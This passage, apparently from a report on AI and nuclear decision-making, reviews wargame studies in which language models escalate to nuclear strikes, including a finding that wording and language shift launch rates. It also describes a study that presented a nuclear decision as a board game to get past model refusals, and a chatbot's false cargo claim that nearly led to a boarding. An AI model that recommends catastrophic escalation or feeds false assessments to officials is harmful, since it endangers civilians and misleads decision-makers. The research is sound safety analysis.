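| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 per cent |

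(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It rarely went nuclear and always lost in games without one, but it reached the level of a tactical strike in every game that had one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes just before the deadline, which an accident turned into all-out war. All six of its wins in 12 matches came in deadline games. The chance of that would be only about 3 per cent if the wins had fallen at random, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

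The wording of the scenarios is a more plausible explanation. Payne did not run the same story with and without a deadline. In one of the deadline scenarios, he told the leaders that the enemy might launch within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to that wording, and Payne acknowledges that its effect can't be fully separated from the deadline's. But GPT-5.2 also went nuclear in a race for mineral deposits, which had a deadline but no threat to the country's survival. That makes it more likely that deadlines matter.

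The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that made a concession could only lose territory. A side could even win with an all-out nuclear attack if its opponent did not launch one too, whereas real leaders would expect to lose cities. But the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the same rules produced very different games. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither copy did more than hint at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

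### Earlier and later experiments

In a similar experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five older models, including GPT-4, in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with human feedback, the usual way of making a model's answers more acceptable to people.

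Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and nuclear moves fell from about six in ten games to none. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion. They could also worry people, because they suggest that a different short instruction could make a model more likely to escalate.

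Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people, also in 2024. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then gave the same crisis to AI models. The game had no nuclear options. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular groups of people.

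The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to multiple-choice questions about 151 situations. About half of the situations were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. In those crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8 to 22 per cent of the time. These results are far less alarming than Payne's, but the models were answering single questions, not trying to escape a losing position or responding to an opponent who had just escalated.

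The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crises a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. DeepSeek's model, from the company named most often in PLA tenders, did so in 25 per cent. In 42 per cent of cases it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked it only once would not see this variation. The results don't show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones, because although the two models that chose nuclear options most often were Chinese, so was the one that chose them least often.

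The language of a prompt can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent. When their side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. But Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win and that launching guaranteed victory, and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

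### Advice rather than control

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that no state plans to let a model decide. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian ones would be the least willing of all. It also points out that none of the 9,000 PLA requests in CSET's collection concerned AI for nuclear decisions. (That is weak evidence, because the collection leaves out classified purchases.)

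In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, agrees that a person will make the decision but worries about the information that person will receive. He expects AI to spread through the sensors, intelligence systems and planning tools that feed into nuclear decisions. Leaders might not know that a model had shaped the assessment they were reading. The chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo, for example, nearly led to a boarding.

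The danger depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to this bias and more realistic about what AI can do. The study describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, to identify aircraft with or without advice from an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much.

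Training therefore seems to help. But an officer who judges AI advice well in a survey may not have time to do so in a crisis. The officer's superiors may also have removed the people who would have checked the advice, as happened with most of Central Command's civilian-harm team before the Iran war.

### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the wargame with human players that bears most directly on faster decisions. Players managed a future crisis in East Asia in which the armed forces had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also chose how much autonomy to give their forces to show resolve. A state that lets its weapons fire without human approval signals that it may be unable to stop them, which is frightening to its opponent but also dangerous. Because this was a single exploratory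 game, it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

In 2022 CNAS ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027, with members of Congress, former officials and specialists playing the two governments. Neither side won quickly. The Chinese team attacked American bases in the region and eventually set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning, despite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The game suggests that a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear even without AI, but the players were Americans guessing at Chinese decisions, and the game did not test how a lead in AI would affect the war.

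The game *Intelligence Rising* simulates the AI race itself, with players running governments and AI companies as the technology improves. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years and reported that races tended to destabilise the game's world and that good outcomes usually needed international cooperation. Players reached agreements, but these were often fragile. The conclusions rest on the impressions of the people who ran the games, and the game's designers were already worried about races.

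### Flash war

A flash war is a war that automated systems start or escalate before people can understand and intervene. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars have called this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans have called it "hyperwar". Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. He thinks a flash war could also happen with people formally in charge, if they rely too heavily on AI recommendations. Hotlines might be too slow to help, and in 2025 Brundage saw no public sign that governments had done much to prepare.

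In the flash crash, a large sale of futures set off trading programs that sold rapidly to one another, and the Dow Jones index briefly fell by about 9 per cent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that military systems could behave the same way, because each would be designed to win its own fight, not to keep the peace.

A chain reaction depends on how many responses each action provokes, as well as on speed. Suppose each automated action provokes an average of 1.5 automated responses, and each round takes ten seconds. After three minutes, the latest round contains nearly 1,500 actions, and a general may still be trying to find out about the first one. If each action provokes only 0.8 responses, the exchange ends after about five actions in total, however fast the machines are. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that rules on what a system may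 do without permission matter at least as much as its speed.

The case for taking flash war seriously rests on RAND's game, the observed speed of targeting and the behaviour of markets. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* adds fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons in the Taiwan Strait set off a nuclear exchange, but these illustrate the danger and aren't evidence for it. The case against is that no flash war has ever happened, even though warships since about 1980 have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. But those guns only defend the ship and give an opponent little to respond to, so their record is weak evidence about systems that could attack without approval.

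Flash war is also less plausible with long-range nuclear missiles than with cyberattacks or short-range drones. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government gains little by deciding in one second instead of five minutes. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic missiles could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes because sensors detect them later. That would put more pressure on states that plan to launch on warning, but people would still make the decision. Nuclear war is perhaps more likely to start after a fast conventional exchange destroys something important, such as a warning satellite, and leaders have to decide in a hurry what the attack meant.

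In 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading stopped a market crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes similar "circuit breakers" for war, which would automatically restrict both sides' AI systems when fighting grew too quickly. It acknowledges that the main difficulty is enforcement, since an exchange can halt trading for everyone but nobody has that power over two armies. An aggressor might also take what it wanted while staying just below the limit. Shares recovered most of their value by the end of the day, but ships sunk in a war would be lost permanently.

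*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a more modest step, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Governments would share information about how they deploy autonomous systems, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

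The pledges leave a lot of room for AI. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that AI would remain subordinate to people, but that his command would use it to speed up decisions. Shanahan notes that the United States removed all mention of nuclear weapons from the final version of its declaration on military AI. An early draft had covered both nuclear decisions and every action "critical to informing" them, a much wider promise than Biden and Xi made.

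Progress since then has been slow. When Trump and Xi met in October 2025, they did not discuss AI in depth, according to CNAS (2026). The next month, Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that the two leaders have their governments work out how to implement and verify the agreement. Early in 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In May, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In September, Kimball still found no agreed definitions,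 rules or means of holding anyone to account.

Nobody outside either government can check whether it is keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could change how much a command system does by itself, and requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person has ten minutes to decide rather than ten seconds. Both governments have good reasons to keep the promise, since neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf. But in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public, Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz found that a nuclear threat could be more believable if an automated system would carry it out. A desperate government might therefore break the promise to convince its opponent that nobody could call off the launch.

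### What specialists and the public think

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, and the interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared military to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict how AI would change international security. These were conversations rather than a poll, and the interviewers work for OpenAI, which sells AI to the government and so benefits if it adopts more. Still, the emphasis on adoption is a little surprising from a company that mainly claims to have better models.

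In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 US adults in spring 2025, roughly four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and about as many wanted to keep safety rules even if these slowed development. AI Frontiers cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", and infers that voters would punish a leader who gave AI a role in nuclear war. It gives no date or sample for the poll. Low trust may also limit reliance on AI less than this figure suggests. In a 2023 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and three co-authors found that Americans were willing to use AI in several areas, including armed drones, even when they did not trust it.

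In a 2025 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. The question was about AI in general, and people in China may be less willing to criticise something their government promotes. If the difference is real, it could help China spread AI through its offices and factories, and perhaps its army. It could also make Chinese officers slower to notice when AI is wrong.
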